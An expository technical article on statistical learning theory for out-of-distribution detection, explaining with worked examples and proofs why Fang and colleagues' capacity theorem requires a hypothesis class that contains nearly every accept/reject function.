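# Why distribution-agnostic out-of-distribution detection seems to require near-universal hypothesis classes

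## What novelty detection asks for and how learnability is defined

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). A self-driving car may meet road conditions absent from its training footage, and a medical-image classifier may receive scans from a hospital that uses different protocols. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give both examples in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* and note that the simplest response is to detect such inputs and abstain from classifying them.

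In the full version of the task, a system must also sort the ID inputs into their classes. One-class novelty detection has a single normal class, so the detector only has to accept each input as ID or reject it as OOD.

One benchmark for novelty detection pairs MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with photographs of textures. All the digits count as one normal class, and a learner must produce a detector from some thousands of digit images alone. At test time the detector receives a mixture of new digits and textures, and it should accept the digits and reject the textures. But the training data contained no textures, and nothing in it indicated that textures would appear rather than items of clothing or street scenes.

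### The claim and its history

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether this task can have the kind of guarantee that statistical learning theory provides for ordinary classification. In one part of the paper, they consider a finite set of possible inputs and a learner that picks its detector from a fixed set of candidate functions. The guarantee has to hold for every pair of normal and novel sources that never produce the same input. They proved that such a guarantee exists exactly when the candidates include every accept/reject function on the input space, except possibly the one that rejects everything. With ten possible inputs there are 1,024 such functions, and the learner needs at least 1,023 of them. They concluded that in the distribution-agnostic case "a large-capacity model is necessary".

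The theorem has two side conditions, which Fang and colleagues regard as mild. The candidates must include the function that accepts everything, and for each input, at least one candidate must reject it. Common families of neural-network detectors satisfy both conditions.

Fang and other co-authors had posed the learnability of OOD detection as an open problem in a 2021 paper on open-set learning. The 2022 paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers' citation, by Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, focused on the impossibility theorems and did not mention the capacity result. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) published an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in April. It keeps the capacity theorem unchanged and adds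 a parallel theory for AUC, the probability that a detector's score ranks a random ID input above a random OOD one. The capacity theorem is Theorem 6 in the conference paper, Theorem 8 in the preprint of the journal version and Theorem 10 in the published journal text.

### Two kinds of error

A detector can reject something normal or accept something novel. Write $h$ for the detector. Its ID risk, $R_{\text{in}}(h)$, is the probability that it rejects an input from the ID distribution, and its OOD risk, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$, is the probability that it accepts an input from the OOD distribution. (Fang and colleagues allow the two errors to carry different costs. Nothing below depends on this, so each error counts as one here.) If a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs are OOD, the detector's overall error rate is the mixed risk

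$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

The share $\alpha$ is the OOD proportion. Invented numbers for four detectors illustrate its effect. Detector A is lenient, detector B is strict, and the other two are the constant detectors, accept-all and reject-all.

| Detector | ID risk | OOD risk | Mixed risk, α = 0.1 | Mixed risk, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.048 | 0.160 |
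| B (strict) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Accept-all | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Reject-all | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

A makes about half as many errors as B when 10% of test inputs are OOD, but B makes fewer than half as many as A when 50% are. Which detector is better therefore depends on $\alpha$, and a training set containing only digits gives no information about $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, even accept-all, which detects nothing, has an error rate close to B's.

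A domain consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and an OOD proportion. It describes one complete test situation, but the learner has access only to the ID part.

### The hypothesis class

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of functions it chooses from, which need not include every conceivable function. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, the class consists of every accept/reject function the network can compute under some setting of its weights. A simpler example is the class of thresholds on a line. The input is a single number, such as a machine's temperature, and each function accepts all readings up to some value $t$ and rejects all readings above it.

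Fang and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a map from training samples to members of the hypothesis class $H$. In standard terms, this is a proper learner, which must return a function from the same class against which its performance is measured. Performance is measured by excess risk, which is the learner's expected mixed risk minus the lowest mixed risk that any function in $H$ can attain on the same domain.

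Low excess risk means that a detector is about as good as its class allows, which may be very bad. Suppose $H$ contains only accept-all. The learner returns accept-all whatever the data, so its excess risk is zero on every domain and the class counts as learnable, although its one detector never detects anything. The side condition that, for each input, at least one candidate must reject it is meant to exclude degenerate classes like this one.

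The usual measure of a class's size is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of marking each input "accept" or "reject", some function in the class reproduces the marking. The VC dimension is the number of inputs in the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single reading, since a threshold above it accepts it and a threshold below it rejects it. They cannot shatter two readings, because no threshold accepts the higher one while rejecting the lower one. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many thresholds. A class that contains every accept/reject function on a space of $m$ inputs has VC dimension $m$, the maximum possible on that space.

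### What counts as learnable

With these pieces in place, the definition of Fang and colleagues fits on one line. OOD detection is learnable for a class $H$ over a given collection of domains if there are a single algorithm $A$ and a single sequence $\varepsilon(n)$, falling to zero as the sample size $n$ grows, such that for every domain in the collection

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R_\alpha(A(S))\right] - \inf_{h \in H} R_\alpha(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon(n).$$

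Here $S$ is a sample of $n$ independent ID examples, $A(S)$ is the detector the algorithm returns, and the infimum is the lowest mixed risk attainable in $H$. The left-hand side is the excess risk, averaged over random draws of $S$.

The definition fixes the algorithm and the error rate before the domain, so the same algorithm and rate must work for every domain. Finding a suitable algorithm for each domain separately would be far easier. Letting the necessary sample size vary between domains would also be easier, and Garov and Chaudhuri study that weaker requirement as non-uniform learnability. The capacity theorem uses the strict version, in which one $n$ must suffice for every domain.

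The same rule applies to the proportion $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues work with collections that contain each pair of distributions at every $\alpha \in [0, 1)$. The training sample comes only from the ID distribution, so it does not depend on $\alpha$, and the learned detector must be nearly the best in the class at every proportion simultaneously. Garov and Chaudhuri instead fix $\alpha$ in advance. They show that this does not affect learnability when every domain is realizable, meaning that the best attainable risk in the class is zero. It can affect learnability when some domains are not realizable.

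### The benchmark from ordinary classification

This definition extends agnostic PAC learnability ("probably approximately correct"; "agnostic" because the class need not contain a perfect function). The inequality above reduces to it when the learner receives labelled examples from the same distribution it will be tested on. By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class of functions that make a two-way choice, such as accept or reject, is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. This guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that the same error rate holds for every distribution.

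On a finite input space the condition is always met. There are only finitely many functions on such a space, so every hypothesis class is finite, and finite classes are agnostic PAC learnable (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning*, 2014). Every class is therefore learnable in ordinary classification on ten inputs. In novelty detection on the same inputs, exactly two classes meet the side conditions and are learnable: the class of all 1,024 functions, and that class without the reject-all function. The contrast is odder still because in ordinary classification a larger class needs more data before its guarantee takes hold, and the standard advice is to keep the class as small as the problem allows.

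The difference lies in which risks the learner can estimate from its training data. A supervised learner has examples of both kinds, so it can measure each function's error rate on the sample and pick the function with the lowest. When the VC dimension is finite, these error rates converge to the true risks uniformly over the class, so the chosen function is close to the best one in the class. A novelty detector can estimate $R_{\text{in}}$ for every function, but it has no OOD examples from which to estimate $R_{\text{out}}$ and no information about the weight $\alpha$ that combines the two.

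Suppose normal readings from the machine with the temperature sensor lie between 40 and 60 degrees. If faults make the machine hot, the learner can set its threshold at the highest reading in its sample. That threshold rejects every fault above 60, and with more data it rejects fewer normal readings, so the class of thresholds does well. If faults make the machine cold instead, every threshold that accepts the normal readings accepts the faults too. The best the class can do then is accept everything when faults are rare or reject everything when they are common, and the learner cannot tell whether faults are rare or common. It also cannot tell that faults are cold, because its training data are the same 40-to-60 readings as before. A supervised learner with a few labelled faults could easily choose between these options.

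### Which domains the guarantee must cover

Learnability is defined relative to a domain space, the set of domains over which the guarantee must hold. A larger space makes the task harder. Fang and colleagues define several such spaces, two of which matter for the capacity theorem.

The total space contains all domains, including those in which the ID and OOD distributions overlap. In these domains, the same input can come from either distribution, so no detector can classify it correctly every time. The total space is the natural counterpart of "every distribution" in supervised learning, but Fang and colleagues prove that no class containing two or more different detectors is learnable over it.

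The support of a distribution on a finite space is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. The separate space is smaller and contains every separable domain, meaning every domain whose ID and OOD supports share no inputs. Each separable domain has a perfect detector, the function that accepts exactly the ID support, though a given hypothesis class may not contain it. Digits and texture photographs plausibly form a separable domain. Fang and colleagues suggest that some harder benchmark pairs may not, and they leave open the theory of novel data that closely resembles the normal data.

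The capacity theorem covers only separable domains, so "distribution-agnostic" in its conclusion means that the learner may assume disjoint supports and nothing else. The term cannot cover all domains, because even the class of all functions fails over the total space, which would make the advice to use a large-capacity model pointless. Under the separable reading, there need not be any minimum distance between novel and normal inputs, the normal inputs need not form a connected or otherwise regular region, and either distribution may put nearly all its weight on a single input. On a space of just ten inputs, there are 57,002 ways to choose the two supports, each with infinitely many possible weightings, and one algorithm with one error rate must handle all of them.

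## The condition a class must meet to be learnable

For a fixed pair of ID and OOD distributions, a detector's mixed risk plotted against the OOD proportion $\alpha$ is a straight line from its ID risk at $\alpha = 0$ to its OOD risk at $\alpha = 1$. Every function in the hypothesis class has such a line. The lowest risk the class can achieve at a given $\alpha$ is the height of the lowest line there, and a different function may have the lowest line as $\alpha$ grows.

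Suppose the class consists of the four invented detectors from the numerical example: lenient A, strict B, accept-all and reject-all. Accept-all has the lowest mixed risk when fewer than about 2.8% of test inputs are OOD. A is best between about 2.8% and 24%, B between about 24% and 95%, and reject-all above that. The curve of lowest attainable risk therefore has four straight pieces and three bends.

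A learner's own curve has no bends. Its training sample does not depend on $\alpha$, so the learner is "forced to essentially guess" the proportion, as Garov and Chaudhuri put it. For a given sample size it has one expected ID risk and one expected OOD risk, and its expected mixed risk is a straight line between them. If the learner is to come close to the best in the class at every $\alpha$, then the curve of lowest attainable risk must itself be straight. Fang and colleagues call this requirement the linear condition. For every domain in the collection and every $\alpha \in [0,1)$,

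$$\inf_{h \in H} R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h \in H} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h \in H} R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

The left side is never smaller than the right, because no function in $H$ has an ID risk below the lowest ID risk or an OOD risk below the lowest OOD risk. The left side can be larger, but the condition excludes that case.

In the conference paper, Fang and colleagues motivate the condition with an experiment. They trained an energy-based detector, which scores each input by combining a classifier's raw outputs, on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 examples, and plotted its estimated mixed risk against $\alpha$. The detector's plots are straight lines, as any algorithm's would be, because of how mixed risk is calculated. The curve of lowest attainable risk was also straight when there was a gap between the ID and OOD distributions, but it was bent when they overlapped, so the detector's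 lines could not match it.

### From learnability to the linear condition

The proof takes a few lines. Write $f(\alpha)$ for the lowest mixed risk attainable in $H$, so that $f(0)$ is the lowest ID risk and $f(1)$ the lowest OOD risk. With $n$ training examples, a learner $A$ has expected mixed risk

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{in}}(A(S))] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{out}}(A(S))],$$

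and neither expectation depends on $\alpha$. Suppose $A$ satisfies the definition of learnability, so that this quantity is within $\varepsilon(n)$ of $f(\alpha)$ at every $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ this means that the expected ID risk tends to $f(0)$ as $n$ grows. At $\alpha = 1$ it means that the expected OOD risk tends to $f(1)$. The expected mixed risk then tends to $(1-\alpha)f(0) + \alpha f(1)$. But it also tends to $f(\alpha)$, so the two must be equal.

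The collections of domains include every proportion $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1, so the definition gives no inequality at $\alpha = 1$. In Theorem 1 (in the numbering of the journal preprint), Fang and colleagues obtain this case by letting $\alpha$ approach 1 and showing that the bound still holds in the limit. The same theorem justifies using such collections. Fang and colleagues call a set of domains strongly learnable if a single algorithm is nearly optimal at every $\alpha$ for each domain in it, and they show that this is equivalent to ordinary learnability over the same set enlarged to include every $\alpha$. Enlarging the set is therefore just a way to express that the learner does not know the proportion.

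The linear condition also implies that a single function in $H$ can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk in $H$. Choose an $h$ whose mixed risk at $\alpha = 1/2$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest. If the condition holds, the ID and OOD risks of $h$ exceed their lowest values in $H$ by an average of at most $\varepsilon$. Neither excess can be negative, so neither is more than $2\varepsilon$. On a finite input space there are only finitely many functions, so some function in $H$ must have both the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk.

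Neither risk has to be low: the class that contains only accept-all satisfies the linear condition on every domain.

Theorem 2 of Fang and colleagues shows that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary for a single pair of distributions combined in every proportion. For each sample size $n$, they choose in advance a function whose ID risk and OOD risk are each within $2/n$ of the lowest, and their algorithm returns it whatever the sample contains. The algorithm doesn't need the data because there is only one possible pair of distributions. The sufficiency result therefore gives little information about learning from examples.

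The "only if" half is the useful one because it gives a way to prove that a class is not learnable. An algorithm that works over a large collection of domains also works on each pair of distributions in it, so the linear condition must hold for every pair. Finding one pair for which the condition fails is therefore enough.

### Two inputs and two detectors

The smallest example of failure has two possible inputs, $a$ and $b$. Every normal input is $a$ and every novel input is $b$. Let $H$ contain only accept-all and reject-all. This class meets both side conditions of the capacity theorem because it includes accept-all and, for each input, a function that rejects that input.

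| | ID risk | OOD risk | Mixed risk, α = 0.1 | Mixed risk, α = 0.5 | Mixed risk, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-all | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reject-all | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lowest in the class | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Accept-all has zero ID risk and reject-all has zero OOD risk, so the linear condition would require the lowest mixed risk to be zero at every $\alpha$. But each function gets one of the two inputs wrong, so the lowest mixed risk is $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$.

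The learner's sample is always $a$ repeated $n$ times. If it returns accept-all, its excess risk approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. If it returns reject-all, its excess risk is 1 at $\alpha = 0$. Choosing between the two with a fair coin gives an expected risk of one half at every $\alpha$, and so an excess of one half at $\alpha = 0$. No other way of randomising has a smaller worst case. None of these numbers depends on $n$, so more data cannot help. Telling the learner that normal inputs are always $a$ and novel ones always $b$ would not help either, because it still would not know $\alpha$. If it knew $\alpha$, it could pick the better of the two functions.

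Another fix is to add the function that accepts $a$ and rejects $b$ to the class. This detector makes no errors of either kind, so the linear condition holds for this pair.

The class of thresholds also fails when the machine's faults are cold. If normal readings are 50 degrees and faults are 20 degrees, no threshold accepts the normal readings and rejects the faults, so the lowest mixed risk is again $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$.

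### Several sources of novelty

So far we have considered only one OOD distribution at a time. In practice the learner does not know this distribution either. For example, the machine might overheat or freeze.

Suppose a class contains two detectors for the machine, whose normal readings lie between 40 and 60 degrees. An upper alarm rejects everything above 60, and a lower alarm rejects everything below 40. The upper alarm is perfect if all faults are hot, and the lower alarm is perfect if all faults are cold. If a share $\beta$ of the test readings are hot faults and a share $\gamma$ are cold faults, the upper alarm misses the cold faults and the lower alarm misses the hot ones, so the lowest mixed risk is $\min(\beta, \gamma)$.

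The linear condition holds despite this problem. Both alarms accept every normal reading, so both have the lowest ID risk. For any fixed mix of hot and cold faults, whichever alarm catches more of them also has the lowest OOD risk. But a learner must choose an alarm after seeing only normal readings, and either choice misses every fault of one type.

Fang and colleagues therefore extend the condition to several OOD sources. Let $Q_1, \dots, Q_l$ be OOD distributions that make up shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_l$ of the test inputs, with ID inputs making up the rest, and let $R_{Q_j}(h)$ be the probability that $h$ accepts an input from $Q_j$. Their multi-linear condition is

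$$\inf_{h \in H}\Big[\big(1-\textstyle\sum_j \alpha_j\big)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \sum_j \alpha_j R_{Q_j}(h)\Big] = \big(1-\textstyle\sum_j \alpha_j\big)\inf_{h \in H} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \sum_j \alpha_j \inf_{h \in H} R_{Q_j}(h).$$

With one source, this condition reduces to the linear condition. For the two alarms, the left side is $\min(\beta, \gamma)$ and the right side is zero, so the condition fails whenever both types of fault occur.

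Lemma 3 of the journal version shows that the multi-linear condition is necessary for learnability, provided the collection contains every mixture of the ID distribution with these sources. As with one source, the learner's expected risk is a weighted sum in which only the weights depend on the shares, so the lowest attainable risk must have that form too. The separable domains meet the requirement on mixtures because a blend of sources that never produce normal inputs never produces one either.

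When the distributions have finite support, Lemma 5 restates the multi-linear condition using a mixture that gives positive weight to the ID distribution and to every source. The condition holds exactly when the functions with the lowest risk on the mixture are those with both the lowest ID risk and the lowest risk on each source. $H$ must therefore contain a single function that minimizes all of these risks at once, not just a different function for each. A version of this requirement, called compatibility, is also sufficient for learnability when the collection contains only finitely many ID distributions.

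Lemma 6 applies the result to individual inputs. It assumes that for each input, at least one function in $H$ rejects it, possibly a different function each time. In any separable domain where both distributions have finite support, each OOD input can be treated as a separate source that always produces that input. For each of these sources, the assumption guarantees a function in $H$ with zero risk. If $H$ is learnable over the separable domains, a single function must have zero risk on all the sources, so it must reject every OOD input in the domain, and it must also have the lowest ID risk in the class. Hence $H$ is not learnable if its lowest OOD risk is above zero on even one such domain.

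Learnability over all separable domains is a stronger requirement than learnability for each separable pair of distributions taken alone. For example, suppose a class on ten inputs contains eleven functions, which are accept-all and, for each input, the function that rejects only that input. This class satisfies the linear condition on every separable domain, because the function that rejects the most common OOD input makes no ID errors and has the lowest OOD risk in the class. By Theorem 2, the class is therefore learnable for each pair alone. But if a domain has only two OOD inputs and they are equally common, every function in the class accepts at least one of them, so the lowest OOD risk is one half. By Lemma 6, the class is then not learnable over all separable domains.

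A small case shows why. If there are ten possible inputs and every training example is the same one, any of the other nine might be novel, but the learner can reject only one of them.

### Inputs that are both normal and novel

In each of these examples, adding the right function to the class would fix the failure on any one domain, but this no longer works when the ID and OOD distributions overlap.

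Suppose $H$ contains at least two different detectors. They differ on some input $x$, which one function $h_1$ accepts and another function $h_2$ rejects. Let the ID and OOD distributions both put all their weight on $x$. Then $h_1$ has zero ID risk and $h_2$ has zero OOD risk, so under the linear condition the lowest mixed risk would have to be zero. But any function that accepts $x$ has mixed risk $\alpha$, and any function that rejects it has mixed risk $1-\alpha$. The lowest mixed risk is therefore $\min(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$, which is positive for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

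This proves Theorem 4 of Fang and colleagues, which states that no class with two or more different detectors is learnable over the total space. The formula is the same as in the example with inputs $a$ and $b$, but the class in that example lacked a function that would have solved the problem, whereas here no such function exists.

The distributions need not coincide completely. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of an input $x$ under the ID and OOD distributions. A detector that accepts $x$ contributes $\alpha q(x)$ to its mixed risk, and one that rejects $x$ contributes $(1-\alpha)p(x)$. For any detector whatsoever,

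$$R_\alpha(h) \ge \sum_x \min\{(1-\alpha)\,p(x),\; \alpha\, q(x)\},$$

and the sum is positive as soon as the distributions share one input and $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Garov and Chaudhuri give the corresponding integral for continuous inputs. Lemma 1 of the journal version follows: if $H$ can bring the ID risk and the OOD risk to zero separately, then a single overlapping domain in the collection makes it unlearnable. Any class that contains both accept-all and reject-all can do this.

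Even a small overlap can prevent learnability. Suppose that one shared input accounts for 5% of normal inputs and 20% of novel ones, and that $H$ contains every function. Even a learner that knows both distributions exactly must either accept or reject the shared input. Rejecting it gives an excess risk of 0.05 when $\alpha = 0$, while accepting it gives an excess risk that approaches 0.20 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The worst-case excess is therefore at least 0.05, or 0.04 if the learner randomises optimally. A detector guaranteed to have an excess risk of at most 0.05 could still be useful, but learnability requires the excess to fall to zero, so this case counts as a failure just as the extreme one does.

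Based on this result, Fang and colleagues recommend trying to avoid overlap between the normal and novel data in one-class detection. Where this is impossible, they suggest using several normal classes, because when these overlap with one another, even the best classifier makes some errors on ID inputs. The lowest ID risk is then positive, so the proof of Lemma 1 no longer applies. They conjecture that OOD detection is learnable in some such cases, but they do not prove it.

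Using a larger or better-chosen class therefore does not help over the total space. On a separable domain, however, any class that contains the domain's perfect detector satisfies the linear condition. Learnability over the separable domains thus depends on which functions the class contains, and one can use Lemma 6 to identify which ones it must contain.

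## Why the class must contain every function but one

Suppose a class is learnable and, for each input, contains some function that rejects it. By Lemma 6, the class must also contain, for every separable domain, a single function that rejects all the OOD inputs and has the lowest ID risk in the class. There are so many separable domains that the class can omit almost no functions.

The capacity theorem of Fang and colleagues makes this exact. It concerns a single normal class and a finite input space $X$. Suppose that the hypothesis class $H$ contains accept-all and that, for each input in $X$, some function in $H$ rejects it. Then OOD detection is learnable for $H$ over the separable domains if and only if

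$$H_{\text{all}} \setminus \{h^{\text{out}}\} \subseteq H,$$

where $H_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all accept/reject functions on $X$ and $h^{\text{out}}$ is reject-all. With $m$ inputs there are $2^m$ functions in $H_{\text{all}}$, because a function can accept or reject each input independently of the others.

### A domain for each missing function

Let $H$ be a learnable class that meets both side conditions, and let $h'$ be any function other than reject-all. The aim is to show that $h'$ belongs to $H$. If $h'$ is accept-all, it belongs by assumption. Otherwise, $h'$ accepts some inputs and rejects others. Let the ID distribution be uniform over the inputs $h'$ accepts, and the OOD distribution uniform over the inputs it rejects. The two supports do not overlap, so this is a separable domain, and $h'$ makes no errors on it.

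Accept-all never rejects a normal input, so the lowest ID risk in $H$ is zero. By Lemma 6, $H$ contains a function $g$ that has zero ID risk and rejects every OOD input, so $g$ agrees with $h'$ on both supports. The two supports together cover the whole input space, so $g$ and $h'$ are the same function, and $h'$ belongs to $H$.

Fang and colleagues argue by contradiction on the same domain, with half of the test inputs OOD. If $h'$ were missing from $H$, every function in $H$ would get at least one input wrong. Each input has positive probability, so the lowest mixed risk in $H$ would be above zero. Since the lowest ID risk is zero, the linear condition would require the lowest OOD risk to be above zero. Lemma 6 rules that out for a learnable class.

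Reject-all is exempt because no domain has it as a perfect detector. Every domain's ID distribution has at least one input, which reject-all gets wrong. Accept-all is never the perfect detector of a separable domain, because the OOD distribution also has at least one input. It is in the class only because the theorem assumes it. On ten inputs, the separable domains therefore require the class to contain 1,022 functions, one for each way of dividing the inputs into nonempty normal and novel groups. Under the side conditions, a class is learnable over the separable domains exactly when every one of those domains is realizable.

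The theorem would be false if either side condition were dropped. On ten inputs, 512 functions accept a particular input $a$. They form a learnable class, although it has only half of all the functions and none that rejects $a$. The learner accepts $a$ and everything in its sample. If $a$ is novel, every other function in the class makes the same mistake, so the mistake adds nothing to the excess risk. The 512 functions that reject $a$ also form a learnable class, which lacks accept-all. Fixing the answer for a second input halves the class again. The side conditions therefore exclude smaller learnable classes that are permanently wrong about some inputs.

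### Three inputs

With three possible inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ there are eight functions, and a learnable class needs at least seven of them. The table shows the risks of all eight when every normal input is $a$ and every novel input is either $b$ or $c$.

| Inputs accepted | ID risk | OOD risk if novel inputs are b | OOD risk if novel inputs are c |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
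| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the class lacks only the function that accepts just $a$. The function that accepts $a$ and $c$ is still perfect if novel inputs are always $b$, and the function that accepts $a$ and $b$ is perfect if they are always $c$. The lowest risk in the class is therefore zero in both domains. But the training sample is $a$ repeated $n$ times in both, so a learner has to make the same choice in both, and only the missing function has zeros in all three columns. A learner that returns "accept $a$ and $c$", for example, makes no errors when novel inputs are always $b$ but accepts every novel input when they are always $c$.

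Randomising can lower the learner's worst expected risk to one third, but no further. Each remaining function has a 1 in at least one column, so the learner's three expected risks add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least one third. The learner can keep all three at one third by choosing with equal probability between reject-all, "accept $a$ and $b$" and "accept $a$ and $c$". More data does not help, because every extra sample is another copy of $a$.

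The proof needs Lemma 6 as well as the linear condition because the class may also lack reject-all. If it does, and $b$ and $c$ are equally common novel inputs, "accept $a$ and $b$" has both the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk in the class. The linear condition therefore holds even though the class is not learnable, as was the case for the class of eleven functions on ten inputs.

The same counting works for any number of inputs, and gives a proof of necessity that uses neither the linear condition nor Lemma 6. Suppose $H$ lacks a function $h'$ that accepts $k$ of the $m$ inputs, with $k$ at least 1. Let the ID distribution be uniform over those $k$ inputs, and consider $m-k$ domains, each with a different one of the remaining inputs as its only novel input. Write $R_x(h)$ for the OOD risk of $h$ when the novel input is $x$, which is 1 if $h$ accepts $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. Every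 function $h$ in $H$ disagrees with $h'$ on at least one input, so

$$k\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \sum_{x \,\text{rejected by}\, h'} R_x(h) \;\ge\; 1.$$

The learner receives the same data in all of these domains, so the inequality also holds for its expected risks. If these risks were all below $1/m$, the left side would be less than $k/m + (m-k)/m = 1$. At least one of them is therefore $1/m$ or more. By the side conditions, the lowest value of each risk over $H$ is zero, so the learner's worst-case excess risk is at least $1/m$ at every sample size. With three inputs, this bound is the one third found above.

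### The memorising detector

To prove the other half of the theorem, Fang and colleagues construct a learner that memorises its training sample. It returns a detector that accepts the inputs in that sample and rejects all others. The detector accepts an input when its nearest training example is less than $d_0/2$ away, where $d_0$ is the smallest distance between two different inputs. On a finite space, the only input that close to a training example is the example itself.

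This detector never accepts an OOD input in a separable domain, because every training example lies in the ID support and no OOD input does. Its OOD risk is therefore zero for every OOD distribution, so the learner needs no information about that distribution. The detector accepts at least one input, so it is not the reject-all function and belongs to the class.

All its errors are therefore normal inputs that did not appear in the sample. An input with probability $p$ is absent from all $n$ draws with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. It contributes at most $pe^{-np}$ to the expected ID risk. This quantity is largest at $p = 1/n$, where it equals $1/(en)$, and adding up over all $m$ inputs gives

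$$\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{in}}(A(S))] = \sum_{x} p(x)\,(1-p(x))^n \;\le\; \frac{m}{en}.$$

This is Lemma 11 of Fang and colleagues, applied with each input as its own cell. The bound does not depend on the ID distribution or $\alpha$, and it falls to zero as $n$ grows, so the memorising learner meets the definition of learnability.

For a million inputs, the bound reaches 1% at about 37 million samples. In their proof, Fang and colleagues instead bound the expected distance from a new input to its nearest training example and divide by $d_0$. This proves convergence, but at a far slower rate. For a million equally spaced points on a line, their bound reaches 1% only at about $2 \times 10^{17}$ samples.

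The expected ID risk of the memorising detector is known in statistics as the expected missing mass, the average total probability of the inputs that a sample leaves out. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) proves the same bound of $m/(en)$ and shows that it is tight up to a constant factor. When $n$ is well above $m$, the worst distribution has one common input and $m-1$ equally rare ones, each with a probability of about $1/n$. With a million inputs and 37 million samples, the rare inputs together account for about 2.7% of normal data, and the sample misses around 37% of them, so the expected risk is about 1%, almost exactly the bound. If all million inputs were equally common, 4.6 million samples would be enough to bring the expected risk down to 1%.

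A learner can also estimate this error from its own training data, using the share of training examples that occur exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. The error in a single training run is also usually close to its expected value. Berend and Kontorovich cite an inequality of McAllester and Ortiz that bounds the probability of a deviation of $\varepsilon$ or more by $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$. With 37 million samples, the chance that the missing mass differs from its mean by at least a tenth of a percentage point is below one in a trillion. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) gives a newer high-probability bound on the missing mass.

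No learner can do much better than memorising across all separable domains. Suppose a learner using the full class has an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ on every such domain. An input $x$ absent from its sample may be normal but rare, or novel. If the normal data are otherwise the same, samples without $x$ follow the same distribution in both cases, so the learner accepts $x$ with the same probability. When $x$ is the only novel input and $\alpha$ is close to 1, nearly all the learner's risk comes from accepting $x$, so this probability can be at most $\varepsilon$. The learner must then reject unseen normal inputs at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the time. For a million inputs and an error of 1%, any learner therefore needs about 36 million samples.

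The memorising detector is a special case of Garov and Chaudhuri's Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. The procedure lists every domain that could have produced the sample and accepts only inputs that are outside the OOD support in all of them. Over the separable domains on a finite space, any input missing from the sample could be OOD, so the procedure accepts only the training inputs. When fewer domains are possible, it can also accept new inputs.

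The guarantee has little practical value for images. Even in pure black and white, there are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit. A new handwritten digit almost never matches a training image pixel for pixel, so a memorising detector would reject nearly all new digits. The task still counts as learnable under the theorem because the number of possible images is finite.

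For tasks with several normal classes, Fang and colleagues prove only that a large class is sufficient. Their detector first accepts or rejects each input, then passes accepted ones to an ordinary classifier. The combined task is learnable over the separable domains on a finite space if the accept/reject part can use every function except possibly reject-all, and if the loss for confusing two normal classes is no greater than the loss for rejecting a normal input.

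### How much capacity the theorem requires

A learnable class on $m$ inputs has at least $2^m - 1$ functions. If it lacks reject-all, it cannot shatter all $m$ inputs, but it shatters any $m-1$ of them, because the function that accepts only the remaining input rejects all the others. Its VC dimension is therefore $m-1$, or $m$ if the class includes reject-all.

| Possible inputs | Functions required | Minimum VC dimension | Samples for the bound to reach 1% |
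|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9 | 368 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 19 | 736 |
| 1,000,000 | a number with 301,030 digits | 999,999 | about 37 million |

The number of functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the number of samples grows only linearly. The memorising learner does not need to search through the functions or compare them. A lookup table with one bit per input, recording accept or reject, has all the capacity the theorem requires. For a million inputs, the table takes 125 kilobytes.

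Fang and colleagues base their conclusion about large-capacity models on the finding that a learnable class "should contain almost all hypothesis functions". They repeat the conclusion in the conference paper's discussion as advice for one-class novelty detection, where they consider a large-capacity model necessary for "good generalization in the separate space".

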